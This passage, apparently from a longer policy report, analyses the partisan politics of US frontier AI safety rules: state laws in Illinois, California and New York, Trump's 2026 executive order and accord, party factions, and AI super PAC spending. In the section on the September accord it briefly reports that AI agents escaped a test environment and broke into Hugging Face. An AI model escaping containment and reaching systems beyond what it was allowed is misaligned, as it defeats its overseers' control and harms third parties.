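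As in California, New York's Democratic legislature passed a tougher bill than the Democratic governor wanted, and the governor made it milder. Hochul did this by negotiating amendments instead of using a veto, and she could draw on SB 53 as an existing compromise. In both states, the strictness of the law depended more on disagreement between the Democratic legislature and governor than on anything Republicans did.

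### Why Illinois Republicans supported a stricter law

Illinois copied most of the California and New York text into SB 315 and added a requirement, found in neither law, that large frontier developers hire independent auditors every year. These developers must also publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and file disclosure statements with the state. The disclosure and whistleblower rules apply from January 2027, and the framework and audit rules from January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

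The chief sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, is a Democrat. She had filed an earlier bill with the same name, SB 3312, in February 2026, but it never reached a floor vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026). She announced the new text on 13 May, and within two weeks the Senate had passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker, also a Democrat, signed it on 6 July, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

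Republicans objected mainly to the audits, and Edly-Allen addressed this by changing the bill. John Curran, the Republican leader in the Senate, complained in committee that nothing in the bill would stop his "next-door neighbor" from becoming an auditor. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Senate Republicans then helped to draft amendments, along with Anthropic, the state's emergency agency and Secure AI, a non-profit that supports regulation. The amendments set out who may carry out an audit, what it must include and how to protect trade secrets. They also delayed the main duties by a year. On 20 May a Senate committee backed one of these amendments by 13 votes to 0, with Curran and three other Republicans voting for it (Illinois General Assembly, *Senate Bill No. 315*, 2026).

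By the end of May, the bill's sponsors included eight Republican senators and three Republican House members, one of them the House Republican leader, Tony McCombie. But according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), only one of the eight senators, Sue Rezin, had signed on before the Senate voted. The other seven joined in the next nine days, when they knew the bill would pass the House or had already seen it pass. Sponsoring a bill that is sure to pass takes little conviction, but politicians don't usually volunteer for a cause they think will anger their own voters.

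Two of the largest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, also testified for the bill. OpenAI said it wanted a consistent national standard aimed at the most capable models. But Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, called the audits an "expensive requirement" and said they broke with the plan for three states to adopt the same rules. TechNet, a trade association, worried that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without agreed standards. The industry was divided, as the makers and users of facial recognition had been when Colorado restricted it in 2022.

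California Democrats had also been working on the auditor problem. As introduced in 2025, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors. Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let approved private bodies certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. A register would address Curran's question about the neighbour without requiring the state to inspect models itself. Protection from lawsuits is more partisan and contentious, because it could attract business support but drive away people who want companies to pay for the harm they cause.

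Jonathan Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania, who wants regulation, told Schweikert that the requirements in the Illinois bill were modest for technology of this scale. He worried that such standards might get "locked in as the long-term norm". Legislators take little political risk in supporting a rule that the two best-known developers endorse and that largely repeats what those developers must already do in California. The Illinois votes are therefore stronger evidence that Republicans will accept disclosure and private audits than that they would accept a power to block a model's release.

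### The party gaps

The tallies alone don't give a party gap, but the number of seats each party held limits how large it could have been. In the Illinois Senate, with 40 Democrats and 19 Republicans, five senators voted no and two did not vote. If all seven were Republicans, 12 of the 17 Republicans who voted were in favour:

| 40/40 − 12/17 | = | 100% − 70.6% | = 29.4 points

If both senators who didn't vote were Democrats, 14 of the 19 Republicans supported the bill and the gap was 26.3 points. The table applies the same reasoning to each vote and assumes that every no came from a Republican. If any Democrats voted no, the gaps would be smaller.

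| Bill and chamber | For | Against | Not voting | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California Senate (May 2024) | 32 | 1 | 7 | 13 to 100 |
| SB 53, early version, California Senate (May 2025) | 37 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| SB 53, final version, California Assembly (September 2025) | 59 | 7 | 14 | 35 to 78 |
| SB 53, final version, California Senate (September 2025) | 29 | 8 | 3 | 80 to 100 |
| SB 315, Illinois Senate (May 2026) | 52 | 5 | 2 | 26 to 29 |
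| SB 315, Illinois House (May 2026) | 110 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The lopsided total for SB 1047 reveals little because many members didn't vote. The two September votes on SB 53 are more informative. Even at the low end, the gap in the Assembly was larger than any in Illinois, and the Senate vote was close to party-line if the assumption holds.

The difference between the California and Illinois votes is hard to explain by the bills' content, because Illinois's SB 315 contains nearly everything in California's SB 53 and is stricter. By May 2026, however, the biggest companies were already preparing to comply with two similar laws, so a third imposed fewer new costs. Models had also become more capable. Schweikert reports testimony that three leading developers had found their own models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon. Illinois Republicans had helped write SB 315, while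 California's senators received the text of SB 53 on the last weekend of the session.

The Illinois result also counts against the simple theory that legislators follow their party's national leader. Five months before the vote, Trump had issued an order discouraging state AI laws. Illinois Republicans still voted for one, and their leaders in the legislature, Curran and McCombie, had signaled support for it. When national and state leaders disagree, state legislators may give more weight to the state leaders, at least if the president isn't paying attention to the bill.

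### Safety bills from Republican-led states

Republicans have written frontier safety bills of their own. The German Marshall Fund, a think tank on US-European relations, counted nine state transparency bills, four proposed by Democrats, four by Republicans and one by sponsors from both parties. The count appears to include the California and New York laws, since the fund describes those two and similar bills in seven other states. If it does, Republicans proposed four of the other seven bills and Democrats two.

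This is good evidence that Republican legislators don't regard frontier safety as the other party's issue, but weaker evidence that the parties are equally keen on it. Republicans controlled more state legislatures than Democrats, so they had more places to introduce such bills, and any legislator can introduce one.

Democrats had more success than Republicans in passing these bills. California's and New York's bills became law, while Utah's HB 286 died in the state Senate after the White House opposed it. Davis Wright Tremaine counted Illinois as the third state with comprehensive rules for frontier developers, so none of the four Republican bills had become a comparable law by then.

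Republican-led states have been more successful with narrower AI laws. North Dakota made it a crime to use AI robots for stalking, and Utah, like Illinois, regulates AI therapists. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis proposed an AI "bill of rights" in December 2025 that dealt mainly with chatbots, children, people's likenesses and data centres. DeSantis was willing to defy Trump over state authority and to impose duties on AI companies, but catastrophic risk from frontier models was not his main concern.

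### Separating party control from party opinion

Every state that has enacted a frontier safety law had a Democratic governor and Democratic majorities in both chambers. This pattern could arise for at least three reasons even if legislators in both parties held identical views, so it doesn't by itself show that Democrats want such laws and Republicans don't.

A Republican majority leader under pressure from the White House can block a bill that most Republican members would support, just as leaders in Congress can. The states also differ in more than their politics. California is home to most of the leading American developers, and California, New York and Illinois are large markets that no developer wants to leave. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine and Crowell & Moring describe the three states' laws as a de facto national standard. With that standard in place, a small state gains little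 by copying it, whichever party controls the legislature.

The third reason is that Republican votes did not decide whether the law passed in either Illinois or California. Democrats held 78 of the 118 seats in the Illinois House, so Republicans could not have stopped SB 315. A minority party's yes votes may reflect real support, or its members may have seen no point in losing a fight over a popular bill. Its no votes have just as little effect on the outcome, which is one reason to be cautious about California as well.

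Comparing similarly worded bills in states controlled by different parties avoids some of these problems. HB 286, a bill in Utah's Republican legislature, resembled the Illinois law, but it included child protection rules and had no comparable system of annual audits. The Illinois bill, like Utah's, met no opposition in its House committee, where all four Republicans voted yes, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *House Committee Roll Call* (2026).

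The bills fared differently only after that. In Utah, the White House lobbied a Republican leader who had the power to stop the bill. In Illinois, similar pressure on Curran or McCombie could have changed some votes but not the outcome. Two states are limited evidence, and Utah's bill might have failed for local reasons. But the comparison is consistent with rank-and-file Republicans in both states being open to a transparency law, and with control of the chamber determining whether the president could prevent one.

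A floor vote on a similar bill in a Republican-controlled legislature would be a much better test, particularly if the White House stayed out of it. If most Republicans voted for the bill when they had the votes to defeat it, that would be stronger evidence than all 110 votes in Illinois.

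## Presidents, party leaders and the factions within each party

The White House helped stop Utah's safety bill by lobbying one Republican leader. A president has even more power over federal policy, because he can change much of it by executive order. Policy on AI safety moved sharply when Trump replaced Biden in January 2025. In 2026, still under Trump, it moved partly back towards Biden's position.

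### What changed when Trump replaced Biden

Biden's main order on AI safety, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, required developers to tell the government when they were training very large models and to share the results of their safety tests. The reporting threshold was 10^26 computing operations, the same figure that Obernolte and Trahan later put in the FRONTIER Act. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over private industry for national defence. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office.

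Biden's government had also created an AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department to test frontier models. The Trump administration has renamed it twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). The new names are weak evidence of how much safety work the government dropped. Government experts were still testing companies' models in June 2026, when the AI Policy Institute asked voters about the testing. WilmerHale expects the new Democratic majorities to ask which evaluations the centre still does and whether changes in its staff and leadership have weakened it.

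The US position abroad changed too. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, and the United States refused to sign the joint declaration. Britain's Labour government also refused, so the decision was not in itself right-wing, but Vance's speech made it fairly clear to Republicans where their leaders stood.

Some of the changes had little to do with severe harm. HSToday reports that one of three AI orders Trump signed in July 2025 removed climate and diversity conditions that Biden had placed on AI infrastructure on federal land. The two parties had fought over such conditions for years, and a Republican president would probably have removed them from any large building programme.

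Trump's order of December 2025 against state AI laws was more directly relevant to safety, because by then California had passed its law on frontier models and New York's was about to follow. In its framework of March 2026, the White House asked Congress to complete the effort against state laws by passing a national standard. This did not divide the parties completely. Maria Cantwell, who had led the Democratic side against the moratorium, broke with her party by signalling that she was open to negotiating over the framework, according to *AI populism's safety problem* in Transformer, a publication about AI policy. A deal would be difficult, according to Transformer, because the White House was reluctant to make concessions and Trump's own supporters were divided.

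### The June 2026 order on frontier models

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. OpenAI announced a similar system, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* says the two announcements reshaped the administration's approach to AI.

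Officials had already begun discussing government checks on models before release. In the spring they briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible executive order, and an early draft would have made the checks compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Some officials publicly compared the idea to the way the Food and Drug Administration must approve new drugs before companies can sell them.

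By May the draft was voluntary and ruled out any compulsory licence. The White House invited technology executives to watch Trump sign it on 21 May, then cancelled. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes an overnight campaign against the draft by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted", a reference to people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. According to Fortune (2026), Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". He signed a revised order on 2 June without a ceremony.

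The revised text was nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). The most important change cut the period of early access that companies could offer the government from 90 days to 30. Mondaq calls this a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. The opponents therefore won a 60-day cut to a review that was already voluntary. They had a bigger success earlier if Tom's Hardware is right that the first draft made the review compulsory, though it isn't clear who persuaded the administration to drop that requirement.

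The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for several agencies to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs much of America's electronic spying and cyber defence, uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners.

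The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, or that was prone to escape its developer's control, could fall outside the process if it was not also unusually good at hacking. The order also does not require companies to share information about their latest models, as Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes. Axios saw the order as a way to postpone a decision about rules for frontier models.

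Cameron (2026) took a stronger view in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. The order was a big shift from Vance's speech in Paris 16 months earlier, but it was much weaker than the Biden order Trump had revoked, because Biden's order required companies to report and Trump's only invited them to. Trump was moving towards Biden's policy while telling Republicans that he rejected it, and he used the order's opening section to praise his administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had imposed.

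### The September accord and Jay Clayton's task force

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers and company leaders issued public warnings over the following weeks. On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

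Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers. Companies promise to monitor what their models can do during training and use, and to prevent them from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

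The outside audits resemble those that Illinois had made compulsory for large developers less than three months earlier. But the accord creates no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, and companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026).

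Republican legislators could still use the accord to defend audits or to argue that a law is unnecessary. Those who had worried about who would carry out audits, or whether audits were a Democratic idea, can now point out that a Republican president has endorsed them.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, but researchers usually use the term for systems far more capable than people. The other members include the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026).

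Clayton, a lawyer and former financial regulator, has no background in the technology industry. His group has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the federal government, Cybernews reports in *Trump announes “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Its report would therefore be due in early 2027. The group will also review how the government learns about AI-related hacks and other incidents, and suggest improvements under existing legal powers. Clayton has called AI a national security issue but rejected calls to pause its development, arguing that other countries would carry on, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

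### Do incidents explain policy better than party does?

The timing fits the idea that incidents now drive federal policy. Trump signed the June order about two months after the release of Mythos, and the accord less than three months after the Hugging Face break-in. The same Republican administration that had stopped using the word "safety" in 2025 was asking for early access to models and outside audits in 2026, so a change in the president's party can't explain the shift.

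Party fits the form of the policies better:

| Date | Federal action | President | Legal duties for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Order on AI safety | Biden | Report large training runs and test results |
| January 2025 | Repeal of Biden's order | Trump | None |
| December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | Trump | None |
| June 2026 | Order on frontier models | Trump | None, but companies may offer early access |
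| September 2026 | Accord with six companies | Trump | None, but companies promise controls and audits |
| October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | Trump | None |

Biden imposed a duty on developers before any incident comparable to the Hugging Face break-in, while Trump imposed no duties even after several such incidents. So incidents seem to have put the issue on Trump's agenda, but his dislike of regulation seems to have limited his response. This compares only two presidents. Another Republican might have done more, and nobody knows what a Democratic president would have done after Mythos.

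Trump also signed the accord five weeks before the 2026 election, when voters in both parties wanted more regulation. The companies' leaders had begun to ask for restraint. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan in September for developing AI responsibly, and Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed with him (Giella 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). A voluntary accord that the companies already wanted would have carried little risk for Trump, even without an incident.

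Events after the election also suggest that incidents don't simply lead to rules. In November, outages disrupted Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN. Clayton said that investigators had found no cyberattack, and Vance told Fox News that he did not see a crisis coming. Three days after his party lost both chambers of Congress, Trump said he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*. The Justice Department did create a new AI task force, but it targets people who use AI to commit crimes, not developers who release unsafe models.

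Incidents have moved some Republicans in Congress further than they moved Trump. Soon after the Hugging Face break-in, Nathaniel Moran of Texas worked with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, on an AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down, and would let three senior officials, including Clayton, step in if a system is causing harm. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed national standards for identifying and monitoring AI agents. John Kennedy, a conservative senator from Louisiana, wrote a bill requiring an emergency shutdown mechanism, but the Senate blocked it in September, Giella reports.

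A shutdown requirement appeals to people across party lines for practical reasons. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, however, argued that AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and that compulsory monitoring would be more useful.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

While the administration was seeking companies' cooperation on security, it was also fighting Anthropic in court. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, after it refused to lift its safeguards on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, and a court suspended the label in the spring of 2026. Transformer reports that the government appealed and added the heads of several unrelated agencies, including the Treasury and health secretaries, to the case. The lawsuit was still unresolved in early June.

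In California, Newsom responded with an order that could let Anthropic keep working with the state government. The order would also require AI companies bidding for state contracts to disclose safety and privacy information. Since Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, his support for Anthropic was probably as much about opposing Trump as about AI safety.

The dispute involved issues, especially autonomous weapons, that had divided the parties before most people had heard of Anthropic. Democrats could see a company refusing to help the government spy on Americans, while Republicans could see a supplier trying to tell the armed forces what to do. Neither view is strong evidence of whether someone would support compulsory safety tests.

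It did give people in both parties a reason to worry about officials having too much discretion. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the June order's provision on trusted partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reports. If the federal government had the power to block unsafe models, Trump's officials could use it against Anthropic, and a Democratic president's officials could use it against Musk's xAI. Clear criteria and court appeals could reduce this worry but would slow the government down in an emergency.

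Anthropic was among the companies that signed the September accord with Trump. Evidently it could oppose the administration on military uses of AI and work with it on voluntary safety measures within the same year.

### Republican factions

Trump's supporters disagree about AI mainly because they disagree about the technology industry. Woolf describes a split between wealthy libertarians from Silicon Valley and the nationalist populists who have long formed Trump's base. A third group cares most about competition with China and sometimes sides with one or the other.

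The technology faction includes Musk, the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel, and allies in Congress such as Ted Cruz. Many of its members think that fast AI development is good in itself and that regulation slows it, a view known as accelerationism. The faction's main advantage is access to the president. Sacks ran AI policy in the White House until early 2026, and he and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were still advising Trump in October. In May, such access was enough to get the signing cancelled in one night.

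Members of this faction don't always deny that AI is dangerous. In September Sacks supported Altman's and Amodei's warnings and the idea of a slowdown, but told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". That position fits his opposition to the May draft if he objects mainly to government involvement. A legislator with the same outlook might praise a company for delaying a dangerous model and still vote against a law requiring the delay.

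The populists include Steve Bannon, the commentator Tucker Carlson, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Ron DeSantis and Josh Hawley, whose safety bill is among the strictest in Congress. They distrust large technology companies and have several complaints about AI, including its effects on children and jobs. They had already clashed with Sacks and Musk over the immigration of skilled workers for technology companies. Angela Paxton, the Texas state senator who opposed the moratorium, generally wants light regulation but told Woolf that society shouldn't "beta-test on our kids".

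Some religious conservatives object to the goal of AI development itself. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican campaign strategist who now runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, attributes their concern to the belief that God created humans in his image and that nothing should replace them. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, calls the attempt to build something greater than the human mind blasphemous. That objection would apply even to a perfectly safe superintelligence, so it could support stricter limits than a worry about accidents would. But a group of Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 asked for AI to accelerate "responsibly" and said they did not want it to slow down.

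The populists have had more success stopping policies than enacting them. They helped defeat the state-law moratorium, but they did not prevent Trump's December order against state laws, and Hawley's bill has not passed. Allen told Woolf that people look to politicians for signals about what to think, and that Trump was presenting technology leaders as "the good guys" while politicians such as Marsha Blackburn and Greene pointed out the dangers. Republican voters therefore get conflicting cues from their party, which may be one reason so few of them have adopted Trump's position on regulation.

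The China hawks want to keep the United States ahead by denying China advanced chips. This puts them in conflict with Trump, who agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers after months of lobbying by Huang. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records showing that the government had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD for Chinese buyers by May, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill while Trump was pressing Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang after a scandal over his relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset.

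Hawks can support or oppose AI safety policy, depending on the measure. Officials who feared foreign hackers were the main force behind the June order, and they wanted 90 days with each model. But Trump and Clayton use competition with China as their main argument against a pause. Voters can't infer much about AI policy from a candidate's promise to be tough on China, because such a candidate could favor compulsory tests or no rules at all for American companies.

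### Democratic factions

Democrats disagree less about whether to regulate AI than about how strictly to do it and which of its harms matter most. The more business-friendly moderates want rules that leave room for innovation. They include Newsom and Kathy Hochul, who both insisted on milder state laws, and Democrats who would accept limits on state laws in return for a federal one. This group has probably shaped safety laws more than any other, because some of its members are or have been governors with the power to sign bills.

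Progressives who focus on workers, consumers and corporate power are more hostile to the AI industry. Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026) identifies five influential progressives who differ from the party's centrists in openly challenging data centres and AI-linked political money. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York representative, has urged Democrats to refuse donations from the industry. This group sees AI as a new case of an old problem, in which a few rich companies gain while workers and neighbourhoods lose out.

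Bernie Sanders shares those concerns but also takes seriously the possibility that AI could end humanity. In September 2026 he announced a proposal to ban superintelligent AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that this debate doesn't follow the usual left-right divide, and that Sanders and Bannon already both oppose data centres.

Sanders has since introduced a bill in the Senate, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, has introduced a companion in the House. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the legislation would pause development of systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process was working. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act, so the pause would cover many more models. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. After the midterms, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona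 Democrat, called for a pause, a cabinet-level AI department and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

Few leading Democrats have gone as far as Bernie Sanders, who called for companies to stop building machines that humans can't control. Axios asked nearly 20 possible presidential candidates whether they supported his call, and only one answered directly, according to *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026).

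Another group on the left thinks the industry has exaggerated what AI can do. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* traces much of this view to the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors, who in 2021 described language models as "stochastic parrots", meaning that the models string together likely words without understanding them. The writer Cory Doctorow has called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine", and left-wing magazines including *The Nation* and *n+1* have made similar arguments.

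Sceptics have some reasonable grounds to distrust AI companies. Matt Bruenig, a left-wing policy writer who doesn't share their view of AI, told Transformer that the technology sector damaged its credibility by promoting cryptocurrencies for a decade. Chief executives also invite suspicion when they warn that their products might destroy the world and then keep building them. But distrust of the companies is a poor basis for predicting what the technology can do. In autumn 2025 *n+1* predicted that AI's progress would stall, weeks before developers released three much more capable models.

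People who think AI is overhyped may still want strict rules on its current uses, such as surveillance or hiring. They have little reason to support preparations for a loss of control over AI, because they don't expect it to become capable enough to escape control. If many Democrats held this view, the party could be hostile to AI companies and still neglect AI safety policy.

Democratic voters seem to take AI seriously, since most of them told pollsters in 2025 that it would threaten humanity's future. The evidence in Transformer's essay is mostly quotations from writers, podcasters and academics, and the essay acknowledges that left-of-centre politicians take AI more seriously than intellectuals do. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, attributed this to politicians' daily contact with constituents worried about what AI can do.

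### The data-centre moratorium

A politician's support for strong policy is a poor guide to what they believe about AI, as a bill introduced by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez in spring 2026 shows. Their AI Data Center Moratorium Act would ban the construction of data centres until Congress passed laws to ensure that AI is "safe and effective", share its economic gains and stop it from raising utility bills. It would also impose broad export controls to keep AI development from moving to countries with weaker rules.

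Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez supported the same drastic measure for largely different reasons. Sanders talked at length about extinction when he announced the bill. Ocasio-Cortez applied the word "existential" to deepfakes, electricity costs and immigration enforcement, according to Transformer.

The difference between Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would matter if Congress offered them only part of what they wanted. For example, a law might hold down electricity prices and tax AI profits to help workers, but leave safety testing to the companies. Someone with the concerns Ocasio-Cortez emphasised might see that as a good reason to lift the ban, while someone with Sanders's fear of extinction would not. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, quoted in Transformer, warns that environmental and labour groups have bigger lobbies and constituencies than catastrophic risk does, so safety advocates are likely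 to lose when the coalition has to choose.

The bill is also an imprecise way to reduce severe risk. It does not define "safe" or "effective", and it would block new data centres for hospital records as well as those for training frontier models. Developers could keep training dangerous models in existing ones. Transformer says the bill has virtually no chance of becoming law, but that populism may be the only way extinction risk gets much political attention.

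People who want to slow AI because they fear extinction already find the alliance uncomfortable. Sanders's adviser Faiz Shakir has accused established AI safety groups of "coziness" with AI development. According to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, those groups and the Sanders camp sometimes support rival candidates in Democratic primaries. Local votes against data centres don't settle the argument either way. Landes says about 33 restrictive local measures passed in the midterms, but that the main concerns were bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

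Trump has the opposite combination of beliefs and policy. When he announced Clayton's task force, he wrote that many people considered AI bigger than the industrial revolution and the internet, yet he opposes binding limits on it. Voters therefore learn little from asking candidates whether they think AI will be powerful, unless they also ask what the government should do about it.

### What Democratic leaders have decided so far

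Democratic leaders in Congress have not settled on one faction's programme. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January 2027, has declined to rule out a special House panel on AI, but incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own powers. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI. Lau and colleagues report that Schumer has not said where he stands.

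Hindustan Times reports that the bills Democrats were preparing in November would address electricity costs, require independent safety assessments of advanced models and clarify when companies are liable for harm. The bills offer something to both moderates and progressives but do not include Sanders's pause.

Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, though Giella suggests he may have to reconsider on AI bills because they have support in both parties. A bill on independent assessments would be the most interesting test, since Trump has already asked six companies to accept them voluntarily. If the bill did little more than make them compulsory, his response would show whether he objects to the assessments themselves or to the government requiring them.

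## Campaign money and the 2026 US midterm elections

Two networks of super PACs each spent more than $50 million on the 2026 elections to influence AI policy. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules that would override state laws, while Public First wanted stricter rules. Both supported Republicans and Democrats, which suggests that a candidate's party does not determine their position on AI.

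### Two networks with allies in both parties

Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that Leading the Future started in August 2025 with around $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the biggest donors. By April 2026 the network and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

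Leading the Future passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Each received $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

Public First formed a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic representative, leads it with Chris Stewart, a Republican, and like Leading the Future it has an arm for each party. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to three super PACs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million, and that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the company's money on elections. That restriction may make little practical difference, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for its other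 work and spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

Journalists often describe the contest as OpenAI against Anthropic. The two companies compete for staff, customers and investors, and WYSU (2026) reports that both were planning to sell shares to the public. Some donors may therefore have had commercial motives as well as beliefs about regulation.

A third group, Guardrails Alliance, entered the midterm campaign in June 2026 to counter industry groups such as Leading the Future. It describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger rules for AI. It has spent much of its money attacking candidates, including Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic representative from California, and Aaron Flint, a Republican candidate in Montana.

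### Why a single-issue donor funds both parties

A donor focused on one law needs enough votes to pass or block it. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Neither party has that many senators, so a donor network that supports only one party can't get a federal law passed. It would also have few allies in Congress whenever that party lost.

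Stopping a law takes fewer allies than passing one, which favours the network that wants less regulation. As NDTV Profit points out, a determined opponent can block or dilute a bill in either chamber, while supporters have to win in both and then avoid a veto. Leading the Future does want one major law, a national framework that overrides state rules, but if Congress does nothing, the industry still avoids stricter federal rules.

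Both networks borrowed their approach from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake raised a huge sum, spent some of it against critics of the industry and used the rest to support friendly or potentially friendly candidates in both parties. Politicians who saw a critic lose had a reason not to criticize the industry, even if Fairshake never spent money against them.

### Why the money went to primaries

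In a general election most voters already know which party they prefer, so advertising persuades few of them. Primary voters can't choose by party and may never have heard of the candidates, and turnout is lower. A few hundred thousand dollars can therefore matter much more in a primary, and in a safe district the winner may hold the seat for decades.

Early in the 2026 campaign, Leading the Future spent $500,000 on Jessica Steinmann and $750,000 on Chris Gober, Republicans who won primaries in Texas in March, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). It then promised $1.5 million for three more Republicans in Georgia, Iowa and Montana. Fox News described those districts as reliably Republican, but with primaries that outside money could decide. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the network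 also thought primaries were a good time to shape a candidate's approach to AI.

Sledge calculated from federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. By late October, only 5 per cent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to competitive general elections. Some observers told Sledge that the groups had retreated because the public had turned against AI. That may be part of the reason, but a single-issue donor would have concentrated on primaries anyway.

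The advertisements often had nothing to do with AI. In the Illinois Democratic primaries in March, AI and crypto groups mostly ran messages about fighting Trump and supporting liberal policies, according to Fortune (2026). Voting for a candidate because of such a message doesn't express a view on AI regulation, so a win for the network's candidate is poor evidence of what voters think about it. These messages also avoid teaching voters to associate one side of the AI debate with their party. Even so, the industry's involvement became a major controversy in Illinois.

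### The Bores primary

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target in November 2025. Bores, a state assembly member and co-author of New York's RAISE Act, was running in the Democratic primary for the safe Manhattan House seat that Jerrold Nadler was giving up.

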